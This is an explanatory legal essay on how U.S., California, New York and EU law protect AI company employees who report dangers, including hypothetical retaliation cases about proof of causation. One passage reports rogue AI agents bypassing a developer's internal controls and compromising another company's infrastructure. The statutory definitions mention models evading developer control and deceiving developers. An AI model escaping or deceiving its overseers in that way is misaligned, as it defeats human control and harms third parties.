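# Remedies for retaliation against AI company whistleblowers: damages, enforcement and deterrence

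## What retaliation is and which laws protect AI company employees

A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation, to someone inside it or to an outside authority. Retaliation is harm an employer does to the worker because of that report. It can be dismissal, a demotion, a threat or a bad reference to the next employer. If a statute forbids the retaliation, the worker can ask a court or an agency for a remedy, which may be money, getting the job back, a court order or a fine on the company.

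American legislators took up whistleblowing at AI companies in 2024 and 2025, after staff at leading developers complained publicly that they could not speak freely about the risks of their own products. The companies hold much of the information about those risks. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator who co-sponsors the main federal bill on AI whistleblowing, said he had long worried about how much more tech companies know about the harms of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do (Senator Coons's office, 2025). If an employee who finds a danger keeps quiet for fear of losing their job, there may be nobody else to report it.

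### Employment at will

The default rule in American employment law is employment at will. Unless a contract provides otherwise, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, and the worker may leave on the same terms. Every state except Montana has some version of this default, and California's is in section 2922 of its Labor Code. Under this rule alone, a manager may dismiss a researcher because the budget shrank, because he dislikes her, or because her memo about a dangerous model irritated him.

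Legislatures and courts added exceptions to this rule piecemeal. Discrimination statutes bar dismissal because of race, sex, religion and some other grounds, and many state courts also bar dismissals that offend a fundamental public policy. An anti-retaliation statute bars dismissal because of the worker's report and leaves the rest of the rule standing. The employer may still dismiss a whistleblower for poor work or in a round of layoffs, so a retaliation case is nearly always an argument about the employer's reasons. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, provides that even a temporary court order in a whistleblower's favour does not stop the company from dismissing her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

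*An Overview of Whistleblower Protections* (Dinoso and Jencka) traces whistleblower statutes back to 1778, when Congress acted after two naval officers faced retaliation for reporting their commander's mistreatment of prisoners. Modern protection has grown sector by sector, and *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin) lists nuclear energy in 1978, federal employees in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. In finance, Congress acted only after the collapse of the energy trader Enron, which led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 crash, which led to the Dodd-Frank Act (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). There is still no single federal whistleblower law, and Congress has not yet passed one for AI, so a private employee's protection depends on her industry, her state and exactly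 what she reported.

### The four elements of a claim

A worker who sues for retaliation generally has to show that they made a protected disclosure, that the employer knew about it, that the employer took an adverse action against them, and that the disclosure was causally linked to that action.

Hanna Weiss tests unreleased models at a San Francisco company. The company is a "frontier developer" under SB 53 because it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In one test, the new model gives what she judges to be expert-level help with a biological weapon. She writes this up for the head of safety, who thanks her but does not delay the release. She then sends her write-up to California's Attorney General. Five weeks later, the company dismisses her and cites a reorganisation.

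An employee's report is a protected disclosure if its subject, its recipient and the belief behind it all meet the statute's conditions. SB 53 covers reports that the developer has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident has to come about in one of a few listed ways, which include expert-level help with a biological weapon. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to a newspaper.

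Hanna needs only reasonable cause for her belief. If later tests show that the model's instructions would have failed in a laboratory, she is still protected as long as her concern was reasonable when she raised it. She must also be a covered employee, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk or a loss of control that injures someone. Her testing job very probably qualifies, though the limits of the category are unclear.

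Hanna can easily show that the company knew about the internal memo, since the head of safety answered it. Showing that it knew about the letter to the Attorney General is harder, because the company may never have heard of it. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower provision, helps a little. In the text that FindLaw publishes, it also forbids retaliation by an employer who believes that the employee has disclosed information or may do so. It therefore still applies if a manager guesses that Hanna is about to contact the authorities and dismisses her first. But in a large company, the person who signs the dismissal may have read neither the memo nor the letter, and Hanna then has to show that somebody who did know contributed to the decision.

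The adverse action in Hanna's case is clear, but other cases are less so, and statutes differ in how much they spell out. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers on SB 53 (also abbreviated TFAIA), gives firing, demotion, cuts in pay or hours, harassment and reassignment to undesirable roles as examples. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, defines retaliation at length, including threats, steps that would damage a former employee's current or future job, and threats to report a worker or a member of her household to the immigration authorities. The immigration provision matters because the AI industry recruits heavily from abroad. If Hanna's company had instead kept her on full pay but quietly removed her access to unreleased models, a California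 court would ask whether the change materially affected the terms of her job. For a safety tester it arguably would, but she could expect the company to dispute it.

Most disputes, though, are about whether the report caused the retaliation. Hanna can point to the five weeks, and the company can produce the reorganisation plan. SB 53 favours the employee here by requiring her to show only that the report was a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar real dispute, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for her objections.

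### Three jobs for one remedy

If Hanna wins, the court's order can compensate her by putting her about where she would have been had the company not retaliated. It can also deter that company and others like it from retaliating in the future. And it can encourage her former colleagues to report bad test results by giving them some reason to think that doing so will not ruin them.

California law requires judges and officials to consider how retaliation affects other workers. A judge deciding on a temporary order under SB 53 must consider the "chilling effect on other covered employees", meaning how far the retaliation deters them from using their rights. Under section 1102.5, the Labor Commissioner, the state official who sets the civil penalty, must weigh both the economic or mental harm to the worker and the chilling effect in the workplace. Under New York's section 740, a court may compensate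 the worker for lost wages in any successful case, but may award punitive damages only where the violation was "willful, malicious or wanton".

One sum of money often doesn't do all three jobs. Suppose the company settles with Hanna for everything she lost, on condition that both sides keep the terms confidential. She is fully compensated, but the company may regard the payment as a tolerable price for being rid of her, and her colleagues know only that she wrote a memo and then disappeared. A large fine payable to the state hurts the company but leaves Hanna with nothing.

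The section 1102.5 penalty goes to the employee and cannot exceed $10,000 per violation. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, compares that with the revenue of a "large frontier developer", which by definition is above $500 million a year. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 roughly every ten minutes. LawAI concludes that the fine will not deter such a firm, but that a damages suit by the whistleblower might.

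Encouragement is the hardest of the three to achieve, because it depends on what a frightened person expects beforehand and very little on what a court does years later. A colleague of Hanna's might expect that the company would dismiss her for reporting, that this would cost her $900,000, and that she would have a one-in-three chance of winning a suit that repaid all of it. Even though winning would fully compensate her, on average she would recover only $300,000 and end up $600,000 worse off, before counting legal fees and the years of waiting. She might also not know that the remedy exists.

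Some federal programmes encourage whistleblowing directly by paying for information, whether or not anyone retaliated against the whistleblower. Dinoso and Jencka put the usual award at 10% to 30% of what the government recovers. Luskin notes that the federal AI bill offers no such awards.

### Why AI fits these laws badly

Most whistleblower statutes protect reports of illegal conduct. Section 1102.5 covers a report that the employee reasonably believes discloses a violation of a statute or noncompliance with a rule or regulation. This works well for false accounts or dumped chemicals, which legislatures prohibited long ago, but they have made few rules for advanced AI. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal law aimed specifically at developers of highly capable systems. A company that sees alarming behaviour in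 testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly, they write, unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a sector-specific reporting rule.

In July 2026 OpenAI said that rogue AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who had warned a government body beforehand, and conclude that her protection would have been unclear. Before the break-in, she would have been reporting a risk rather than a possible offence. Under SB 53 she would have needed to be a covered employee, and to argue either that the company was already breaking the act or that an escape put more than 50 people or $1 billion of property in danger. The second argument seems hard to make for an intrusion into one startup's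 servers, though perhaps not for whatever the same agents might have done next.

SB 53 narrows the gap, partly by creating new legal duties. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Breaching any of these rules now violates California law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5, even one not covered by SB 53's own whistleblower protections. LawAI considers this expansion of what people can report the act's major success, but it criticizes the threshold for reports of danger that don't allege a legal violation, calling it unprecedented. New York's law, by contrast, can protect a warning about serious harm to a single person.

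There is a case for limiting protection to reports of illegality, or at least for setting a high threshold. A court can measure a report against a statute, whereas "danger" in a young field is partly a matter of opinion, and an employer may fear that every lost argument over a launch date will become a protected disclosure. LawAI concedes that people whose job is risk will tend to send better-informed reports. New York instead addresses the worry by normally requiring an employee to make a good-faith effort to raise the matter with a supervisor, and to give the employer a reasonable chance to fix it, before going to a public body. The exceptions include imminent and serious danger, a reasonable fear that evidence would be destroyed, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. This seems a better filter than a minimum number of people harmed, because an employee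 knows whether she has spoken to her supervisor but usually cannot tell whether a failure would hurt 30 people or 300.

Very few people at an AI company see a dangerous test result, so even an anonymous report may narrow the possible sources to a handful of employees. AI company employees also receive much of their pay as equity compensation, shares or similar units that they earn in stages, and a company can threaten it in ways that the drafters of a statute about lost wages did not anticipate. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, before the company backed down. Almost anything worth reporting at an AI developer may also involve a trade secret, and Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information.

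### The laws and where they stand

| Law | Reports it protects | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5, California Labor Code | Suspected violations of law, in every industry | In force |
| SB 53 (Labor Code sections 1107 to 1107.2) | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act, by covered employees of frontier developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Suspected violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
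| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Securities or shareholder fraud and breaches of federal securities rules, at publicly traded companies | In force |
| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Violations of securities law, reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792, H.R.3460) | AI-related violations of federal law, unanswered dangers and security vulnerabilities | Bill, not enacted |
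| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019) | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, the AI Act included | In force through member states' own laws |

These laws overlap, and a worker can bring claims under more than one. SB 53 makes its remedies cumulative with those under every other California law, so Hanna would plead section 1102.5 alongside it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that the California model has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

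The two financial statutes, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, apply to AI safety warnings only indirectly. According to the text on OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* page, Sarbanes-Oxley covers companies with registered securities and subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is such a company. Its employees may be protected if what they disclose implicates fraud on investors or a breach of the securities regulator's rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Luskin sees a similar possibility under Dodd-Frank where a company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or courting investors. Under both acts, a safety warning must therefore also bear on a possible securities violation. If a company has told its investors nothing false, neither act protects an employee who believes that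 its model could help someone make a weapon.

Europe's directive does not cover Hanna in San Francisco, but a colleague in her company's Paris or Dublin office could use the national law that implements it. LawAI notes that the directive protects family members, which SB 53's new sections do not. Section 1102.5 does have a family clause, which matters in a region where couples often both work in AI.

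The federal bill would change the most. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with Coons and four other senators, and it went to the Senate's labour committee. Its definition of an "AI violation" includes any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law is broken. The 1989 statute that protects federal employees also uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger". In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a must-pass measure. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. Less encouragingly, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican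 senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

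## Who may sue, and over which reports

A private right of action lets an injured person sue without waiting for a government body to act. Hanna Weiss, the dismissed safety tester, has this right in California. She can hire a lawyer and file in the superior court, whatever the Labor Commissioner or the Attorney General thinks of her case. If she could only complain to an agency, officials would decide how thoroughly to investigate and whether her evidence was good enough.

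Legislatures sometimes forbid a practice without saying who may sue over it. Courts must then decide whether to infer a right of action, which they have grown reluctant to do. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), a card dealer claimed that his employer's tip-sharing policy violated the Labor Code. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim because neither the wording nor the history of the section at issue clearly showed that the Legislature meant to let workers sue under it.

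SB 53's Section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, does not expressly give employees the right to sue. But it lets a court award fees to "a plaintiff who brings a successful action" and sets the burden of proof for civil actions under the section. A company would therefore have a hard time arguing that nobody can sue under it.

California's courts have also created a claim for dismissals that violate public policy. Gordon Tameny said that the oil company Atlantic Richfield had dismissed him for refusing to help fix petrol prices, and in 1980 the state's Supreme Court let him sue. The policy must be based on a constitution, statute or regulation, but a statute can support the claim even if it doesn't itself give anyone a right to sue. Hanna's lawyer would probably add this claim to the statutory ones.

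### The federal route and the deadlines

A California employee can take a retaliation complaint to the Labor Commissioner or, under section 244 of the Labor Code, go straight to court. The published text of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require her to file first with the Secretary of Labor, under a procedure that Congress wrote for airline whistleblowers. Labor Department investigators examine the complaint and issue findings. Either side can object and get a hearing before an administrative judge, then ask the department's review board to review the decision.

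If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the claimant may move her case to a federal district court and have a jury trial, unless her own bad faith caused the delay. A contested case is unlikely to get through all those stages in six months, so a claimant who wants a jury can usually get one. A claimant who can't afford a lawyer may prefer to stay with the department, because its investigation is free.

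The deadlines differ a great deal.

| Claim | Where it starts | Time to file |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 or SB 53, for damages | California superior court | Three years (for SB 53, probably) |
| Section 1102.5 or SB 53, agency complaint | Labor Commissioner | One year |
| Dismissal against public policy | California superior court | Two years |
| New York section 740 | Court | Two years |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Labor Department | 180 days |
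| Dodd-Frank | Federal court | Six years from the retaliation or three from learning the key facts, capped at ten |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted | Labor Department | Apparently 90 days |

SB 53 has no deadline of its own, so California's general three-year limit for claims created by statute probably applies.

The bill in the last row gives employees less time than it appears to. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for two non-profit groups that support the bill, describes the time limit as six years from the retaliation or three from discovery, whichever is later, up to ten years. (Read literally, the bill bars a suit once either limit has passed, which would leave the ten-year cap with no effect.) But these limits apply to the lawsuit, which an employee can bring only after complaining to the Labor Department. The bill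 sets no deadline for that complaint and borrows the airline procedure, which allows 90 days. If Hanna's company dismissed her on 1 March, she would have until 30 May to complain, and she could lose the federal claim while still negotiating her severance.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's own protections bind only frontier developers. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known ones, OpenAI and xAI. Newer models have very likely brought in others since. Companies often don't publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so an employee may have to prove that the act applies to her employer before anyone considers her report.

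She must also be a covered employee, and that depends on what a "critical safety incident" is. The act lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leading to death, injury or property loss;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- deception by a model against its developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially increases catastrophic risk.

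Many people at an AI company do some work on one of these. LawAI thinks a broad reading could cover a substantial share of the staff, while a narrow reading could cover only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. The courts may decide which reading is right.

If a whistleblower's report alleges a danger but no breach of the act, the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. The definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* sets thresholds for harm and also requires one of three kinds of model behaviour. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. If a criminal directs a model to attack a power grid, the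 risk falls outside the definition, however many people the attack could kill, because a human is in charge.

The danger must also be "specific and substantial". Federal judges have long applied a nearly identical phrase in the statute for federal employees. Teresa Chambers, who ran the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that thin staffing was making parks and roads less safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how bad it would be, and Chambers later won her job back. A California judge might ask the same questions under SB 53, but the danger would also have to meet the catastrophic threshold, which Chambers did not face.

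The employee needs reasonable cause to believe all this. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, for which the act sets a looser standard. A covered employee may use it if she believes in good faith that there is such a danger. LawAI points out that an employee could use the channel properly, on an honest but thinly supported belief, and have no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company worked out who she was and punished her. The act does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

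The list of recipients also has gaps. Covered employees may report to "a federal authority", but the act doesn't define the term, and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, yet section 1107.1 does not list that office as a recipient for employees' reports. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a violation of law to the office, but neither section protects one who only warns it of a catastrophic risk.

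### Reporting a breach of SB 53

An employee who fails to meet one of these conditions may still be able to rely on section 1102.5. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves that section, even for employees outside the covered category.

An accountant at Hanna's company processes a settlement with someone injured by an out-of-control model. He finds that the company never reported the incident to the state, although the 15-day deadline passed long ago. He is not responsible for managing critical safety incidents, but he has reasonable cause to believe that the company violated a California statute by failing to report. Section 1102.5 therefore protects him if he tells the Office of Emergency Services or any other government agency, his supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

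The same protection covers reports that a large developer has broken its own safety framework. If the framework promises a particular test before release and the company skips it, an engineer can report the omission without estimating how many people might die.

The strength of this protection depends partly on how much the company promised. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, complains that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. An employee of a company with a detailed framework can check its conduct against many specific commitments. Vague commitments are harder to break, and a report that the company broke one is easier to dispute. Employees of developers with the vaguest frameworks may therefore have the least protection under section 1102.5.

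### The federal bill and New York's law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply to almost any business that pays someone to work, with no computing threshold. It would protect employees in any role and independent contractors, including former ones. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has power to deal with the problem.

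The main dispute over the bill's scope is about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond to". The bill would protect a report of such a failure when there is a substantial and specific danger, whereas the federal employees' statute protects a report of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, that nobody knows what an appropriate response is, and that an employer could use any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. They expect the question to take years of case law to resolve.

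Timing seems a worse problem than the double burden, which may be a little lighter than they suggest. The bill also protects information about conduct that the whistleblower "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so she could be wrong about both the danger and the response and still keep her claim.

When Hanna sends her memo to the head of safety, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so there is arguably no failure for her to report. By the time she writes to the Attorney General, the company has read the memo and kept its release date, so her position is much stronger. The phrase might therefore give the least protection to the first internal warning, which is usually the most useful.

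New York's section 740 addresses the same concern more clearly. The employee need only reasonably believe that the conduct is illegal or dangerous. A separate rule requires her to give the employer a chance to fix the problem, but only before she goes to a public body. Unlike California's law, section 740 also covers independent contractors.

The bill is narrower than California's law in one respect, because it covers violations of federal law but not state law. An engineer who reported only a breach of SB 53 would have no federal claim unless the breach also left a danger unaddressed. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding violations of state AI laws, since the states have been legislating faster than Congress.

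### How scope has decided real cases

Many claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act have failed because of the act's limited scope. Gitau and colleagues write that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the act in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects the employees of a public company's contractors as well as the company's own staff. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that managed and advised Fidelity's mutual funds, which were public companies with no employees of their own. Both alleged that their employers had retaliated against them for raising concerns about the funds. The act forbids a public company's contractor from retaliating against "an employee",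 and the majority read this to include the contractor's own employees. The firms argued that the act covered only a public company's own staff, which would have left almost nobody in the mutual fund industry protected. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority's reading could let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an employee who reports only inside the company cannot sue for retaliation under Dodd-Frank. The statute defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, said it dismissed him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He sued under Dodd-Frank because he had missed the 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley.

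SB 53, section 1102.5 and the federal bill all protect internal reports, so they would not exclude Hanna's memo for being internal. But if a researcher at a listed AI company tells only her manager that the company is misleading investors, she is in the same position as Somers under federal law. She has 180 days to file a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley and cannot use the longer Dodd-Frank deadline.

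### Some hard cases

AI companies often hire contractors as red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults. California's protections cover employees, so a company may argue that they exclude a red-teamer on a six-month contract. She can respond that she is legally an employee, because California presumes that a worker is one unless the company proves, among other things, that the work is outside the usual course of its business. An AI developer would struggle to prove that about testing its own models, although the rule has many exceptions. New York's law and the federal bill also cover independent contractors, so she would not need this argument under either.

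Suppose an outside evaluator at a non-profit tests a developer's unreleased model under an access agreement, unpaid by the developer. She tells the Attorney General that the company misreported her results, and the company cuts off her access. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the federal bill would not help her against the developer, because she doesn't work for it. They would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. LawAI reads SB 53 as excluding evaluators too. A lawyer might cite *Lawson* to argue that she is still "an employee" who assesses these risks, but no court has accepted that argument for SB 53, and relying on it would be risky.

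She is in a better position if her own employer, the non-profit, dismisses her to please the developer. California courts have applied section 1102.5 to reports of violations by third parties, so she could probably sue the non-profit. That may not help her much if the non-profit has no money and the developer caused the dismissal.

LawAI uses the example of a risk to 49 people to criticise SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In practice the threshold is less exact than it looks, because it applies to a risk, which is always uncertain. An employee whose best guess is 49 victims may reasonably believe that there is a material risk of 60. But the rule excludes her if there could not be more than 50 victims, for instance because the model controls machinery at a plant with 30 workers. It also excludes reports about a model that might contribute to hundreds of deaths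 one at a time, since these would not come from a single incident. Section 740 could cover both situations, and so could the federal bill if the company had not responded properly.

None of the three laws protects an employee who takes her warning to a journalist or a safety non-profit. Teresa Chambers could talk to a newspaper because the federal employees' statute covers many public disclosures. The EU directive also protects going public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. Gitau and colleagues want a similar exception in the federal bill. An employee who writes to the Attorney General and then talks to a reporter keeps her protection for the letter, but the company can say that it dismissed her for talking to the reporter.

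A security engineer might discover that an outsider could copy the weights of the company's best model. He is a covered employee on LawAI's broad reading, since stolen weights can lead to a critical safety incident. He would still have to connect the weak security to a catastrophic risk, for example by arguing that a thief could use the model to build a weapon. Section 1102.5 may be simpler, because under it he can report the company for failing to take security measures it promised in its framework.

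The federal bill would suit him best. It separately protects reports of any security lapse that could allow theft of AI technology, and he would not have to show a danger to the public or an inadequate response. But this protection covers only technology at or near the state of the art, so a report about an older model might not qualify.

### Is SB 53 too narrow?

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. LawAI similarly argues that the act doesn't require companies to tell the state about a catastrophic danger found in testing, and leaves that disclosure to an unclearly defined subset of employees. An employee who misjudges whether she belongs to that subset may find out only after she has lost her job and sued.

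The limit should bring better-informed reports, and it spares officials, who have few AI specialists, from reading every worried message from a large company. LawAI itself says the Attorney General's office needs access to more expertise. Keeping some reports within a small group also helps security, since a warning about a weapon may include some of the instructions for making it.

Secrecy is a reason to limit who may receive a report, though, and SB 53 already does that. As for quality, the "reasonable cause" test already excludes employees with no grounds for alarm, whatever their job. Limiting protection to certain jobs mostly loses well-founded reports from employees in other jobs, such as an engineer who comes across a dangerous result while fixing something else. The threshold of 50 people is even harder to defend, since New York has no such threshold.

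### The bill in Congress, and whether federal law could override SB 53

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has many supporters but has made little progress. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the Senate labour committee in favour of it. US Congress records from mid-2026 showed that neither the Senate bill nor the House version had got past its first committee. Congress has only the last weeks of the session left to pass it, alone or as part of the defence bill.

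Other federal proposals could have removed protection by preempting, or overriding, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). That December, a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) urged Congress never to trade federal whistleblower protections for preemption.

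In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had introduced the House version of the whistleblower bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. For three years, it would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but it would leave in place laws of general applicability and common-law remedies.

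Section 1102.5 would survive because it applies to every industry. Section 1107.1 is less certain to survive. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the preemption clause to affect SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois most. Bullock thinks courts would ask whether a state law has the effect of regulating development. The draft defines development as activities such as training a model and deciding whether it is safe to deploy. It does not list dismissing an employee, so California could argue that its employee protections should survive even if SB 53's transparency rules are preempted.

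If those rules no longer applied, employees could not claim protection for reporting a breach of them. The draft would replace many of them with similar federal duties, and section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so the accountant with the unreported incident might keep his protection. Hanna could lose more, because her report concerned a danger and perhaps no violation, and the draft would not replace section 1107.1 if a court struck it down. Bullock calls the lack of effective whistleblower protections a serious defect, but adds that Trahan's office has signalled it may be willing to fix the problem.

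Federal proposals have since mostly moved away from overriding California's law. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. BillTrack50 summarises it as preempting new state obligations on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and does not mention employment protections. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft by Senate negotiators would override state AI laws. But by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and none of the three leading proposals (her new version, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act) would preempt stronger state laws. Congress has enacted none of these proposals, and SB 53's employee protections remain in force.

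## Proving that the report caused the punishment

Once an employee has shown that she made a protected disclosure, she has to prove that it led her employer to punish her. Employers hardly ever admit to retaliation, and they can nearly always point to another reason for a dismissal, such as a missed target, a reorganisation or a broken rule. Sometimes they have invented the reason, but often it is partly true, because the employee did do something wrong and her manager was also angry about her report. Lawyers call this a mixed-motive case. Its outcome can depend as much on how the statute defines causation, and who has to prove it, as on what happened.

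### Three definitions of cause

Ravi Menon is a researcher on Hanna's team. He tells the head of safety in a memo that a new model gives usable advice on making a nerve agent, and that the company skipped a test it had promised in its published safety framework. A month later, the security team finds that he broke the data-handling rules by copying test transcripts to his own laptop so he could work at home. His manager dismisses him. The dismissal letter mentions only the laptop, but the manager had written to a colleague that Ravi had been "a headache since that memo".

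To prove that his report was a but-for cause of his dismissal, Ravi must show that he would probably still have his job if he had not made it. The report need not be the only cause. If the company would have overlooked the laptop incident had he not made the report, both are but-for causes. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the US Supreme Court adopted this test for workers who say their employers punished them for complaining of discrimination.

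A motivating factor is one of the employer's actual reasons, whether or not it changed the outcome. California uses a version of the motivating-factor test in discrimination cases, requiring the factor to be substantial. In *Harris v. City of Santa Monica* (2013), a bus driver said the city had dismissed her because she was pregnant, and the city said she had performed badly. The California Supreme Court held that an employer who proves it would probably have dismissed the worker anyway owes no damages and need not reinstate the worker. A court can still order the employer to stop discriminating and to pay the worker's legal fees.

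A contributing factor is anything that played a part in the decision, even a small one. Sarbanes-Oxley and SB 53 both use this test.

Suppose a jury accepts that the memo was a real and substantial reason for Ravi's dismissal, but also thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed him for the laptop alone.

| Test | What Ravi must prove | What the company must prove to avoid damages | Result at 60% |
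|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | He would probably have kept his job without the report | Nothing | Ravi loses |
| Motivating factor (California's version) | The report was a substantial reason | It would probably have dismissed him anyway | The company broke the law but owes no damages |
| Contributing factor, as in SB 53 | The report played some part | It is highly probable that it would have dismissed him anyway | Ravi wins damages |

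If the jury put the chance at 20%, Ravi would win damages under all three tests, and at 98% he would win under none. Jurors don't report percentages, but many real disputes fall between these extremes, where the choice of test decides who wins.

### What each side must prove

Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her punishment (a preponderance of the evidence). The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway "for legitimate, independent reasons" (Labor Code section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw). California judges tell juries that clear and convincing evidence makes a fact highly probable. Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code applies nearly identical rules to claims under section 1102.5.

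Employees usually have to prove the first step with indirect evidence, such as a short gap between report and punishment, a sudden fall in performance ratings, or an employer's explanation that keeps changing. If the manager recommends firing Ravi because of his memo, and an executive follows that recommendation without knowing about the memo, the company is still liable. Courts call this the cat's paw theory, after a fable in which a monkey gets a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire.

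At the second step, the company must prove what it would have done without the report, which is harder than proving what its rules allowed. Ravi's lawyer would ask for the records of everyone who broke the same data-handling rule. If the company dismissed two of the last six and gave the other four a written warning, it will struggle to show that Ravi's dismissal was highly probable. If it dismissed all six within a week, it has a strong defence. In Hanna's case, the important evidence is the reorganisation plan. It would help the company a great deal if the plan listed her job before she wrote her memo, and hurt the company if somebody revised the plan the week after.

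The company's reason for dismissing Ravi must also be "independent" of the report. Suppose the security team examined his laptop only because his manager wanted something to use against him after the memo. He did copy the files, but without the report the company would not have found out, and so would not have dismissed him for it. If a routine scan of every laptop had found the files, the reason would be independent.

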